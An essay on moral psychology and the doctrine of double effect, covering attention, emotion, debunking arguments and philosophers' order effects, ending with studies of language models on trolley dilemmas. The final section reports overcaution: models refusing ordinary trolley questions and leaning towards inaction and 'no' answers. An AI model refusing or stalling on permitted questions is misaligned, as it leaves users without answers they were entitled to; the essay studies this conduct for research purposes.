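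In eye-tracking studies that also used trolley cases, passive observers looked more at the victim than at the wrongdoer. Before deciding, people who had to choose whom to sacrifice looked more at the person they would choose, and afterwards they generally avoided looking at him. Vance and Werner take this as evidence that attention is sensitive to victimhood. It may be, but a man about to die would attract attention whether or not someone was wronging him.

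In another experiment, participants had to say which side of a screen showed more dots. On some trials the experimenters paid them for accuracy, and on others for choosing a particular side, which gave them a reason to cheat. When cheating would earn them money, they spent less time looking at the dots that revealed the correct answer. Avoiding this evidence can make it easier for people who cheat to believe they answered honestly.

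Most of these findings are correlations, so people's moral judgements might be affecting where they look, instead of the reverse. A study by Teoh and colleagues is more informative because it controlled where participants looked first on some trials. Participants had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. On the controlled trials, the experimenters chose at random whose payoff participants had to look at first. What participants saw first affected how generous they were when they had 1.5 seconds, but not when they had 10.

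#### What attention can't supply

Hutton agrees that attention helps people notice what matters and describe it accurately, but he objects that it makes them aware only of non-moral facts. Joan can notice that the woman is uncomfortable without realising that she ought to give up her seat. She needs something else to get from noticing the discomfort to recognising the obligation, and Hutton thinks it is emotion.

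He illustrates the point with Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that executions could be justified if they helped society progress. Tolstoy then watched an execution in Paris. He wrote that when he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, he knew that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen.

Hutton argues that horror can explain why Tolstoy changed his mind about capital punishment, but attention to the facts of an execution can't. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine did, and he would hardly have considered it an objection to capital punishment if a friend had reminded him that severed heads make a noise. Hutton thinks an emotion can make something seem wrong, which gives a person some reason to believe it is wrong unless they have grounds to distrust the emotion. Emotions also draw attention to their objects, so the patterns of attention that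 Vance and Werner describe may be effects of emotion.

Tolstoy's experience is also a problem for Väyrynen, because a habitual inference from Tolstoy's beliefs about progress should have led him to approve of the execution. Perhaps Tolstoy had never stopped believing that killing helpless people is wrong, and his theory had outweighed that belief until he saw the guillotine. It is hard to tell from one man's recollection. If horror instead changed his mind independently of his beliefs, the horror was closer to a learned reaction than to an inference.

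Emotion isn't a reliable guide for everyone. Hutton acknowledges that some people have learned to condemn others for unusual but harmless sexual preferences. He claims only that emotion can give moral knowledge to people who have suitable emotional habits and heed reasons to doubt their feelings.

### Intuitions as intellectual perceptions

Some philosophers compare moral intuitions to perceptions without claiming that people see wrongness with their eyes. John Bengson and Elijah Chudnoff think that an intuition presents a proposition as true, much as vision presents an apple as being on the table. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, argues that moral psychology doesn't need such "intellectual perceptions", because more familiar mental states explain everything that they are meant to explain.

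Moral intuitions come quickly and without effort, but so do emotions and automatic beliefs. Moral intuitions are also more compelling than guesses, but this could be because an emotion holds the person's attention or because the person is highly confident.

The best argument for intellectual perception is that an intuition can persist after a person has rejected it. Someone may decide that the brother and sister in Haidt's story did nothing wrong, and still feel that they did. This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. Cecchini replies that people can also remain afraid of bungee jumping when they know it is safe. He adds that intuitions vary far more between cultures and individuals than visual illusions do, and that they tend to weaken slightly when people reflect on them, while visual illusions do not.

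Chudnoff also gives the example of a schoolboy who accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because his teacher has proved it: if x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, so 9x = 9 and x = 1. The boy still finds the result mysterious. A college student realises that 0.999… is the sum 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + …, which gets closer and closer to 1, and the equation now seems obvious. On Chudnoff's view, the boy has made an inference, while the student has had an intuition, in which he seems to be aware of what makes the equation true.

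Cecchini thinks the student has just reached his answer with less effort and has a satisfying sense of understanding. Moral intuitions often come without that sense, as they did for many of the people who condemned the siblings. Chudnoff's account fits the double-effect pattern particularly poorly, because most people can't say why they judge harm as a means more harshly, so they don't seem to be aware of what makes their verdict true. Chudnoff could reply that people may be aware of something they can't put into words, but then his theory would be hard to distinguish from unconscious inference.

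### Do people see moral words more easily?

Psychologists have looked for moral perception in the laboratory, mostly with printed words. In 2014, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel flashed strings of letters for about a twentieth of a second, followed by a mask, and asked people whether each string was a word. Some words were moral, such as "justice", "victim", "hero" and "evil", and the others were non-moral words of similar length and frequency. People recognised the moral words more often, which Gantman and Van Bavel call the moral pop-out effect.

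The abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2014), reports three experiments. The effect appeared only when the words were barely visible, not when they were easy to read or shown too briefly to see. Moral words tend to be more emotionally arousing, but Vance and Werner report that a difference remained after Gantman and Van Bavel statistically controlled for arousal.

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl suspected that the explanation was semantic priming, in which reading one word makes related words easier to recognise. The moral words, such as "justice", "victim" and "evil", were related to one another, but the non-moral words were not. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about fashion and then with words about transport, and both sets showed the same advantage over unrelated words. People are unlikely to have a special perceptual sensitivity to clothes or vehicles, so the original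 result is weak evidence that they have one for morality.

Gantman and Van Bavel defended their interpretation by appealing to motives. Hungry people are better at detecting words about food, so people concerned about an injustice might be better at detecting words about morality. The researchers later reported that exposure to justice reduced the pop-out effect. Simple priming wouldn't predict this, because a story in which the criminal is caught should bring moral words to mind as readily as one in which he escapes. But a motive could make words easier to recognise by making their meanings easier to retrieve from memory, without changing how the words look.

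Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020), in *The time course of moral perception*, used electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) to find out when the difference arises. The brain responded differently to words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and to moral and non-moral words 100 milliseconds after that. The researchers conclude that moral words may gain priority after the brain first encodes what is on the screen, but before later memory processes and preparation of a response.

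One would expect this order if readers first recognise a word and then register its meaning. That doesn't settle the dispute, because readers need memory to know what "victim" means, and related words could speed up that retrieval. Running the EEG experiment with fashion words would help. If responses to those words also differed from responses to unrelated words after about 300 milliseconds, the timing would not be specific to morality.

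Even if Gantman and Van Bavel are right that moral words are easier to see than other words, this wouldn't show that people perceive wrongness. The printed word "evil" isn't evil, and "hero" and "justice" don't name wrongs. The effect would show at most that people prioritize moral topics, which fits Vance and Werner's account of attention better than the claim that people perceive wrongness itself.

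#### Pictures that people weren't watching

*Automatic detection of moral information* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of people helping or harming others. When an unusual picture interrupts a run of similar ones, the brain produces a distinctive response within about 150 to 400 milliseconds, even if the viewer is busy with something else. Twenty students watched a small cross for changes while pictures appeared behind it for 300 milliseconds each. A typical block contained 60 pictures of one kind and 15 of the other. In a separate phase, they had to attend to the pictures to spot an occasional house or forest.

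Rare immoral pictures produced an early response, and its size didn't depend on whether the students were attending to the pictures. Rare moral pictures produced only a later response. Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain detects moral information automatically, with a bias towards the negative.

It is at least as likely that the brain detected harm, as people can do from a brief glimpse of a scene, without detecting that anyone had acted wrongly. On a nine-point scale of harm, a separate group of raters gave the immoral pictures an average of 7.03 and the moral ones 1.41. The experimenters used the same pictures as both the common and the rare kind, so the appearance of any single picture can't explain the result. But if the immoral pictures shared a visible feature, such as raised fists, the brain could have responded to that. Adding pictures of painful but justified acts, such as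 a doctor setting a broken leg, would test whether wrongness makes any difference.

### Different ways to misjudge one scene

Suppose a woman sees a man drag a screaming child towards a car, and it strikes her as wrong. But he is the child's father, and he has just pulled the child out of traffic.

If the woman perceived wrongness, she misperceived the scene. It might still look wrong to her after someone explained what happened, just as a visual illusion can persist after it is explained, and she would have to learn to disregard how it looked.

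If she made a habitual inference, the impression should fade when she hears about the traffic, but the habit will remain. If she has absorbed the idea that a man alone with a child probably means harm, for example, she will suspect the next father too, and since the inference feels like seeing, she may not think to check it. Väyrynen argues that moral perception would be no safer if people's beliefs shaped it, because an experience shaped by a prejudice is no better evidence than the prejudice itself.

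She may also have watched the child's face and never noticed the lorry that had to brake. In that case, her reasoning from what she noticed could be faultless, and going over it again wouldn't reveal the mistake, so she would need to look somewhere else. The experiment on dividing money suggests that directing people's attention can change their decisions, at least when they are in a hurry.

Biased attention might explain part of the reaction to Footbridge, since people tend to picture the one victim more than the people his death would save. It explains the two boat cases less easily, though readers may think about the passenger more in the means version because the story mentions his weight. Researchers could test this by tracking people's eyes as they look at a drawing of the boat and the swimmers and listen to one of the two stories. They could then direct both groups to look at the passenger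 for the same length of time. If the means version still seemed worse, differences in where people looked couldn't fully explain why.

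## Does the origin of a bias show whether it is an error?

People who rate the means version of the boat case as worse may be making a mistake, or they may be responding to something that matters. Both versions end with one passenger dead and five swimmers alive, and no rating scale can show whether the pilot's plan should also matter. Some psychologists and philosophers think it would help to know where the tendency comes from. They argue that we have less reason to trust it if it comes from a quirk of the mind.

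### The debunking argument

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Against the doctrine of double effect, it runs like this:

1. The intuitions that support the doctrine come from mental mechanisms that didn't develop to track what matters morally.
2. Intuitions from mechanisms of that kind are weak evidence about right and wrong.
3. The case for the doctrine rests largely on those intuitions.
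4. So the doctrine loses much of its support.

Cushman defends a cautious version of the view that a bias's origin can show it is an error. Psychologists disagree about the mechanism, but on most accounts the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is a by-product of other processes, such as how people judge intentions or choose sub-goals. Mikhail's theory is a partial exception, because it includes a moral rule that treats the two kinds of harm differently. Cushman doubts that natural selection would favour such a rule, since the victim dies in either case.

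He also considers what moral condemnation is useful for. Someone who wants to hurt people, or who acts knowing that people will get hurt, is probably a danger to others in the future. But the two pilots know the same things and presumably want the same things, so they seem equally dangerous.

The argument is persuasive largely because people are unaware of the distinction. Cushman thinks that if everyone consciously accepted the doctrine, philosophers would learn little from that, because people once believed just as explicitly that the sun went round the earth. A hidden influence is more worrying because it probably affects philosophers too, and they have relied heavily on their intuitions about invented cases to defend the doctrine.

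Cushman concludes that the doctrine "looks like a psychological mistake", but he doesn't claim that it is false. It may still happen to match a moral truth or make people's lives go better. He thinks psychology has only put the burden of proof back on the doctrine's defenders.

This concession matters because an accidental origin isn't always a reason for distrust. Humans didn't evolve to do calculus, but we trust it because we can check the answers in other ways. The second premise is therefore plausible only where we have no independent check.

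The argument about future danger also assumes that the point of condemning people is to predict what they will do next. A defender of double effect can reply that condemnation is also about how the agent treated the victim, and that the two pilots may have treated their victims differently even if they are equally dangerous.

### Do philosophers do better?

If philosophers could set aside irrelevant influences, the hidden origin of an intuition would matter less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with about 300 philosophers and 900 other academics. Participants rated pairs of cases on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Some saw Switch before the push, and others saw the push first. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many gave both cases the same rating:

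| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers with PhDs who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw the push first tended to call both the push and the switch bad. When the switch came first, people tended to accept it, but many still condemned the push.

Later in the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving them. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first said that using the death as a means is worse, as the doctrine implies, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first.

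The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of a pair of stories about luck, such as the one about the two drunk drivers. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among the ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel thinks that philosophers here use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to find principles that justify verdicts with other causes. This fits a model by Cushman and Greene (2011), in which people build general moral principles from their intuitive responses to particular cases, so a principle can change when those responses change.

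#### The follow-up

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the story, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

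The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the effect in philosophers.

The result about the doctrine did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire differed from the earlier one in several ways, including the other stories and the instructions to reflect. So there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes the principles they accept.

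Another result from the follow-up supports Cushman's argument more directly. Half of the participants read a version of the footbridge case with a trapdoor instead of a push, a difference that doesn't matter under the doctrine. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading about the push, compared with 50% after the trapdoor. They seem to have attributed their reaction to the doctrine when it was partly a reaction to the pushing. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

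#### What order effects count against

We can identify order effects as errors without a theory of where moral intuitions come from. We need only a minimal moral assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, which is that diverting a trolley doesn't become worse because of the story someone read a minute earlier.

But most of the instability is in the verdict on Switch. On a scale where 7 means extremely bad, its average rating in the follow-up rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. The push's rating changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. If we distrust whichever verdict changes more, we should distrust the verdict on Switch, which permits killing one person to save five.

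Di Nucci draws a similar conclusion in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*. He reports that the intuition in favour of turning the switch is neither widespread nor stable, and argues that double effect solves the trolley problem only if turning the switch really is permissible. "Not stable" seems fair, but "not widespread" is hard to accept as a general claim, because participants in the web study by Hauser and colleagues widely approved of turning the switch.

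Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that people may learn something from one case that properly changes their view of the next. Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks experts are unlikely to have learned anything new about trolleys from a short questionnaire. Horne and Livengood also point out that perceptual judgements show order effects, and nobody gives up on perception because of them. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says that their size and frequency matter. In the studies of moral judgement, the order of the cases typically changed the answers of 10% to 20% of participants.

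Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the results puzzling for a different reason. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's reply, she imagines someone asking Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the global poor. Singer has written about this for decades, so he would remember his old answer rather than work out a new one. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should also remember their earlier answers, and the order of the cases can't change what those were.

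Rini suspects that many of these philosophers had never settled on a view. That wouldn't threaten philosophy as long as they don't build theories on their intuitions about trolleys. But in the follow-up, philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less affected, which is evidence against her suspicion. Rini replies that academics don't like to describe their professional opinions as unstable, so their reports may be weak evidence of stability. She may be right, but then it's unclear how a philosopher could tell whether her own intuitions are reliable.

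As Cushman accepts, answering a questionnaire also isn't much like thinking about a problem for years. But a whole discipline can meet its cases in a particular order, which may influence its judgements. The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised this possibility for cases where the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one. Many moral philosophers think turning the trolley is permissible there, but they first met the looping track alongside Switch. Otsuka showed his students a footbridge case before a looping case, and most of those who voted thought that turning the trolley was wrong. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to worry that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' judgements.

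Fitzpatrick (2014) argues in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* that the double-effect pattern is too robust for order effects to explain it away. The web study's main figures avoid order effects because they count only the first case each person saw.

### Greene's argument, and the premise it needs

Joshua Greene has used psychology to argue against deontological judgements in general. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, reconstruct his arguments step by step. The simplest starts from personal force:

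1. Personal force strongly influences people's verdicts on trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in such cases.
3. So these verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected that arguments like this depend on a moral premise, here the claim that personal force makes no moral difference. Experiments can show that people react to personal force, but they can't establish that premise. Once we accept it, we have reason to ignore personal force without any evidence from brain scans.

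How much this objection matters depends on the feature. Few people would defend the view that muscular force makes a killing worse, so critics can assume that it doesn't without much argument. But the dispute over double effect is about whether it matters that a harm is a means, so an opponent who assumes that it doesn't matter has assumed the conclusion.

Even for personal force, the argument doesn't show which verdict to give up. People may be too sensitive to force when they judge the push, or they may take the killing in Switch too lightly because the agent uses no force on the victim. Greene acknowledges both possibilities.

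#### Unfamiliar problems

To choose between them, Greene argues that fast, automatic responses in general work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for a situation, but that we shouldn't expect them to work in new ones. He thinks trolley cases, climate change and global poverty are all new in this sense. Since he attributes deontological judgements to the automatic system and utilitarian judgements to conscious reasoning, he concludes that we should trust the utilitarian ones more when a problem is unfamiliar.

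Stephen Butterfill's course notes contain a related but broader argument. If fast processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, philosophers shouldn't base their arguments on quick judgements about strange cases, whichever theory those judgements support.

Dale and Gawronski use results from the CNI model to attack the link between types of judgement and types of process. Besides the finding that cognitive load makes people prefer inaction, two results cause trouble for Greene:

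- When people said whether they would perform the action themselves, instead of whether it was acceptable, they preferred inaction more but were less sensitive to norms.
- When people were in a happy mood, they were less sensitive to norms but no less inclined towards inaction.

Greene's theory links deontological judgement to negative emotion, which should be stronger when people imagine doing the harm themselves and weaker when they are happy. The result about imagining oneself is the opposite of what the theory predicts if deontological judgement means following norms, and the happiness result doesn't fit if it means preferring not to act. Dale and Gawronski admit that asking "would you do it?" changes more than how personally involved people feel, so that experiment is less clear than it looks. Still, Greene's neat division between emotional deontologists and reasoning utilitarians is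 hard to defend on this evidence.

It is also unclear what makes a problem unfamiliar. The footbridge case is unfamiliar if we describe it as stopping a trolley with a stranger's body, which nobody has had to do, but quite ordinary if we describe it as shoving another person aside to get what one wants, which nearly everyone has seen. Greene's argument works only if there is a reason to prefer the first description.

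### Unconscious reasoning and reasons about using people

Joshua May, who worked on the meta-analysis with Adam Feltz, argues that unconscious inference can be good reasoning. This seems right for inferences about the facts in the boat case. A reader who unconsciously infers that the pilot needs his passenger overboard has drawn the correct conclusion from the story, even if she can't explain how she reached it.

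A rule can be learned rationally and still be a bad rule. Children may be rational to infer a narrow rule against intentional harm, as Nichols thinks, but this shows only that they are good at working out which rule the adults around them follow. Children in a society with cruel rules could learn those rules just as rationally.

Defenders of double effect therefore need to offer more than an account of where their intuitions come from, and some do. On Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine, the man on the footbridge can complain that someone used him as a piece of equipment. The man on the side track also dies, but he has no such complaint because nobody used him. A person could accept or reject this reason for the distinction without knowing the trolley cases.

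Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, argues from moral theory instead. Many people think there are limits on harming some people to help others. Critics call these limits narcissistic, roughly because they seem to be about avoiding wrongdoing oneself. Nye argues that a theory of these limits needs something like double effect to avoid the charge. If he is right, the doctrine has support that doesn't come directly from judgements about particular cases.

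Intuitions remain part of the debate, however. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites Cushman's paper as evidence that many people find the doctrine intuitively appealing. This is surprising, because Cushman's paper stresses how small the effect is and suggests that it is a mistake. A philosopher may also find Quinn's reason convincing because she already dislikes the idea of pushing the man. Schwitzgebel's results make that suspicion reasonable, though he notes that someone who is rationalising can still arrive at the truth.

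Fitzpatrick gives defenders of the doctrine some support from psychology. He compares several formulations and argues that a version of Quinn's best fits ordinary people's verdicts. If he is right, the mechanism behind those verdicts responds to roughly the feature that Quinn gives us a reason to care about. The mechanism could have arisen by accident and still pick out something important. Quinn's account fits the boat case less well, although that case isolates the effect best. The pilot gets rid of his passenger without using him, so Quinn's objection to using people doesn't obviously apply.

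The debunker has a similar problem. The view that only the number of deaths matters is also a moral view, and its appeal has a psychological explanation. Cushman's theory traces it to model-based evaluation, which compares outcomes and didn't develop to discover moral truths either. Anyone who rejects double effect because of its origin should be willing to ask whether this view's origin counts against it too.

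### Mistakes about facts and disagreements about values

The debate over whether biases are perceptual or inferential can make it easier to work out whether a bias is an error, because some steps in reaching a moral judgement represent facts and others evaluate them.

Viewers judged a shooting more intentional when they saw it in slow motion, apparently because the gunman seemed to have had longer to think. How long he had is a fact that anyone can check by timing the original footage, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about ethics. If a juror condemns the gunman because she thinks he had four seconds when he had one, she has made a mistake, and we can say so without taking a view on how bad the shooting was.

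The boat cases are different because measuring the boat more carefully won't settle whether the pilot acts worse in the means version. The story already states that the passenger's weight is holding the boat back, that he will drown and that the five will live. Two readers can get all of this right and still disagree about whether the pilot acts worse.

Whether a bias is perceptual or inferential does not determine whether it is a factual error or a matter of opinion. The woman who took a father for a kidnapper may have inferred something false, which would be a factual error. And if people could literally see wrongness, misperceiving it would be an evaluative error, which camera footage could not correct. To know whether we need a moral premise to call a bias an error, we have to ask what the faulty step was about. Whether that step was perceptual or inferential matters more for choosing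 a remedy.

Part of the effect in the boat case could still come from a factual error. People see a means as more intentional than a side effect, so perhaps some readers of the means version conclude that the pilot wants his passenger dead. That would be a mistake, because his plan needs the passenger off the boat and would work just as well if the passenger survived. An experimenter could add that the pilot throws the passenger a life jacket and hopes he will live, then ask readers in both groups what the pilot wants. Any difference in the moral ratings that came from the false belief should disappear. If readers who agreed about what the pilot wanted still rated the two versions differently, it would be much harder to call that difference a mistake without taking sides on double effect.

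One way to identify an evaluative error without taking sides is to ask the people who have the bias. Some participants in the 2006 study said physical contact should not have influenced their judgements, but few had noticed the distinction between means and side effects. A researcher could point out this distinction and ask whether it should matter. Anyone who said "no" but went on rating the means version as worse would be wrong by their own standards. The first study of philosophers suggests some caution, though, because what people say about the principle may depend on which cases they have just read.

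## Do AI systems show these biases, and where do they come from?

A language model may condemn the push in Footbridge and approve of turning the switch, even if it was trained only on text and has never seen or performed a push. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) treats this contrast as its clearest sign that the models' verdicts follow a human pattern. Because the models can't have a bodily aversion to pushing, the paper attributes the contrast to how human cultures write about personal force, possibly reinforced by later safety training.

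Even if AI systems can show the double-effect pattern without perception, it doesn't follow that people infer it. Someone blind from birth can learn that ripe tomatoes are red by talking to people who can see, but her knowledge doesn't show that sighted people work out colours by inference.

Similarly, if people condemn the push because it looks violent, they will write down their verdicts, and a model trained on their writing can pick them up. The same would happen if their verdicts came from inferences about plans or from childhood punishments. A double-effect pattern in a language model is therefore compatible with all three explanations of the human pattern.

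If a model that has learned only from text shows a moral judgement bias, then text, or the feedback people gave during training, is enough to pass that bias on.

Researchers can roughly separate these two sources because developers train models in stages. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two versions can show at which stage a tendency appeared. Researchers can't make this comparison in people, because people learn to speak and are corrected for bad behaviour during the same years.

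Training on ratings also resembles the model-free learning in Cushman's theory. It makes answers more or less likely depending on whether raters liked them, whatever their reasons. If raters dislike answers that recommend pushing people off bridges, the model can learn to avoid such answers much as a child learns to avoid pushing. But this resemblance comes from how engineers train models, so it isn't evidence that people acquire the bias this way.

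The argument holds without qualification only for text-only models, such as the smaller Llama and Mistral models in some of the studies below. Many current systems also learn from images.

### Switch and Footbridge

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each of the two trolley cases 1,000 times to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answers straight away, while o1-mini first generates a chain of reasoning. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and never approved of the push. o1-mini approved of pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers and of the push in 40.1%. They concluded that ChatGPT's advice had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew.

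They used only one wording for each case, and it named the dilemma without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models and added three other wordings. One described the case in full. Another asked whether the action was morally permissible instead of asking "Should I?" The table shows how often each model said yes with these two wordings, out of 100 requests:

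| | Switch, described | Footbridge, described | Switch, "permissible?" | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 94% | 43% | 97% | 9% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o approved of the switch only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer or gave no clear answer. Both new wordings raised its approval rate to almost 100%. So its reluctance had more to do with giving advice about killing than with any objection to the switch.

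Himmelreich calls the yes answers to Switch utilitarian, which is the usual label but can mislead here because the doctrine of double effect also permits turning the switch. The two views differ only on Footbridge, and GPT-4o's answers to both cases match the doctrine.

The table doesn't show a consistent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. When the prompt described the cases, the gap between Switch and Footbridge was 100 points for both non-reasoning models, but 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. (The gap among people in the web study by Hauser and colleagues was 78.) When the question was about permissibility, o3's gap grew to 88 points and GPT-4o-mini's shrank to 8. GPT-4o-mini's answers are hard to interpret, because in Switch it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because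 these are four different models.

A gap of 100 points may not reflect a strict rule. Yes/no questions exaggerate small preferences even among people, who differ from one another. Asking one model the same question 100 times removes that variation, so a slight but steady preference could produce the same answer every time.

Results were unstable even for a single version of a model. GPT-4o's answer to Himmelreich's original Switch prompt was yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. He suspects that OpenAI changed something outside the model, such as a safety filter.

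#### What counts as an answer

How a study scores refusals can completely change its apparent result. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes a version of the push. It scores any refusal as the default outcome, in which the trolley kills five people, on the grounds that inaction also has foreseeable consequences.

In Himmelreich's data, o3-mini refused to answer the original Footbridge prompt 86% of the time, said no 12% of the time and said yes 2% of the time. *CORDA*'s rule would add the refusals to the no answers, so o3-mini would be scored as leaving the five to die 98% of the time. The rule is fair for scoring a system that controls a switch, because a refusal there does leave the trolley running, but it is poorly suited to studying moral judgement. Pfeffer and colleagues think the refusals they saw most likely came from restrictions on violent content, which could block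 an answer whether it was yes or no.

#### Levers in many situations

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems, some deliberately absurd. They gave each problem under ten ethical framings, such as utilitarianism, fairness and loyalty to family, and compared the resulting 3,780 answers with public votes on the same problems.

In the original trolley case, 73% of about 15 million votes were for pulling the lever, and all the models in the study's table of answers pulled it. When saving the five meant sacrificing oneself, only 38% of voters pulled the lever, but all the models still did. The models' answers may reflect how people write about self-sacrifice more than how they would vote on it.

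Reasoning models were more decisive than the other models, but their answers were not consistently closer to the public's. The models' answers were closest to the public's under framings based on altruism, fairness and virtue. The models often disagreed with one another under framings based on kinship, legality or self-interest.

Since every answer was about pulling a lever, the study can't show whether the models judge pushing someone differently. Testing models for the double-effect pattern requires minimal pairs, as it does with people. In an early test of this kind, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, as people did. Both models are now several generations old.

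### Doing nothing and saying no

There is more evidence about omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of it (described in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did.

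They did this whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so in the CNI model their answers showed a stronger general preference for inaction (I), not just more respect for norms (N).

Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Someone who answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has contradicted herself. A second study with reworded dilemmas and a third with everyday conflicts from an online forum found both biases again.

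An experimenter who asks only one question, such as "Should I act?", can easily mistake a habit of saying "no" for a preference for inaction, because both lead to the same answer.

#### Separating the answer from the way of asking

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to pull them apart. He asked ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families about 20 dilemmas, most of which set the greater good against a moral rule. Each dilemma came in pairs of questions, one asking whether the model approved of a course of action and the other whether it opposed it. Let p₁ be how often the model supports the greater good when "yes" expresses that support, and p₂ how often it does so when "no" expresses it. Then:

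stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says yes to "Do you approve of the sacrifice?" 20% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose the sacrifice?" 30% of the time. Answering "no" to the second question supports the sacrifice, so p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.7. The stance is −0.1, which is close to neutral, while the bias is −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". An experimenter who asked only the first question would report that the model opposes the sacrifice 80% of the time.

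Huang also changed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, to divide the bias into parts. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, the largest overall bias was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall bias (−0.08) with reasoning off. But it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever proposition the question contained, even with neutral labels, and a check that only compared "approve" with "oppose" would have missed this.

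The human double-effect pattern is small, so biases of this size could easily hide a similar pattern in a model. They could also create a false pattern if a researcher asked "Is it permissible?" about the side-effect case and "Is it wrong?" about the means case.

#### With reasoning on and off

Huang's experiment also compared the same models using different amounts of step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Overall bias moved closer to zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In GPT-5.6-Luna, overall bias stayed the same as reasoning increased, but the tendency to affirm the proposition fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

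A model may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of its answers. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore be comparing two sets of nearly identical answers, unless the researchers check how much reasoning the model generated.

Huang also had each model rate the two courses of action on numerical scales, which measures its stance without yes/no questions. Opus 5's ratings changed by only about 0.06 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it reasoned as much as possible. In that model at least, reasoning made the answers more consistent but did little to change which side they favoured. This is a reason to be wary of the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Some of the apparent change between models may come from how the question's form affects their answers.

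These dilemmas include sacrifices and omissions, but they don't come in pairs that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Huang's results show that current models still have biases in how they answer, and that reasoning can reduce them. Testing whether reasoning also shrinks the double-effect pattern would require using the same method with cases like the two boats.

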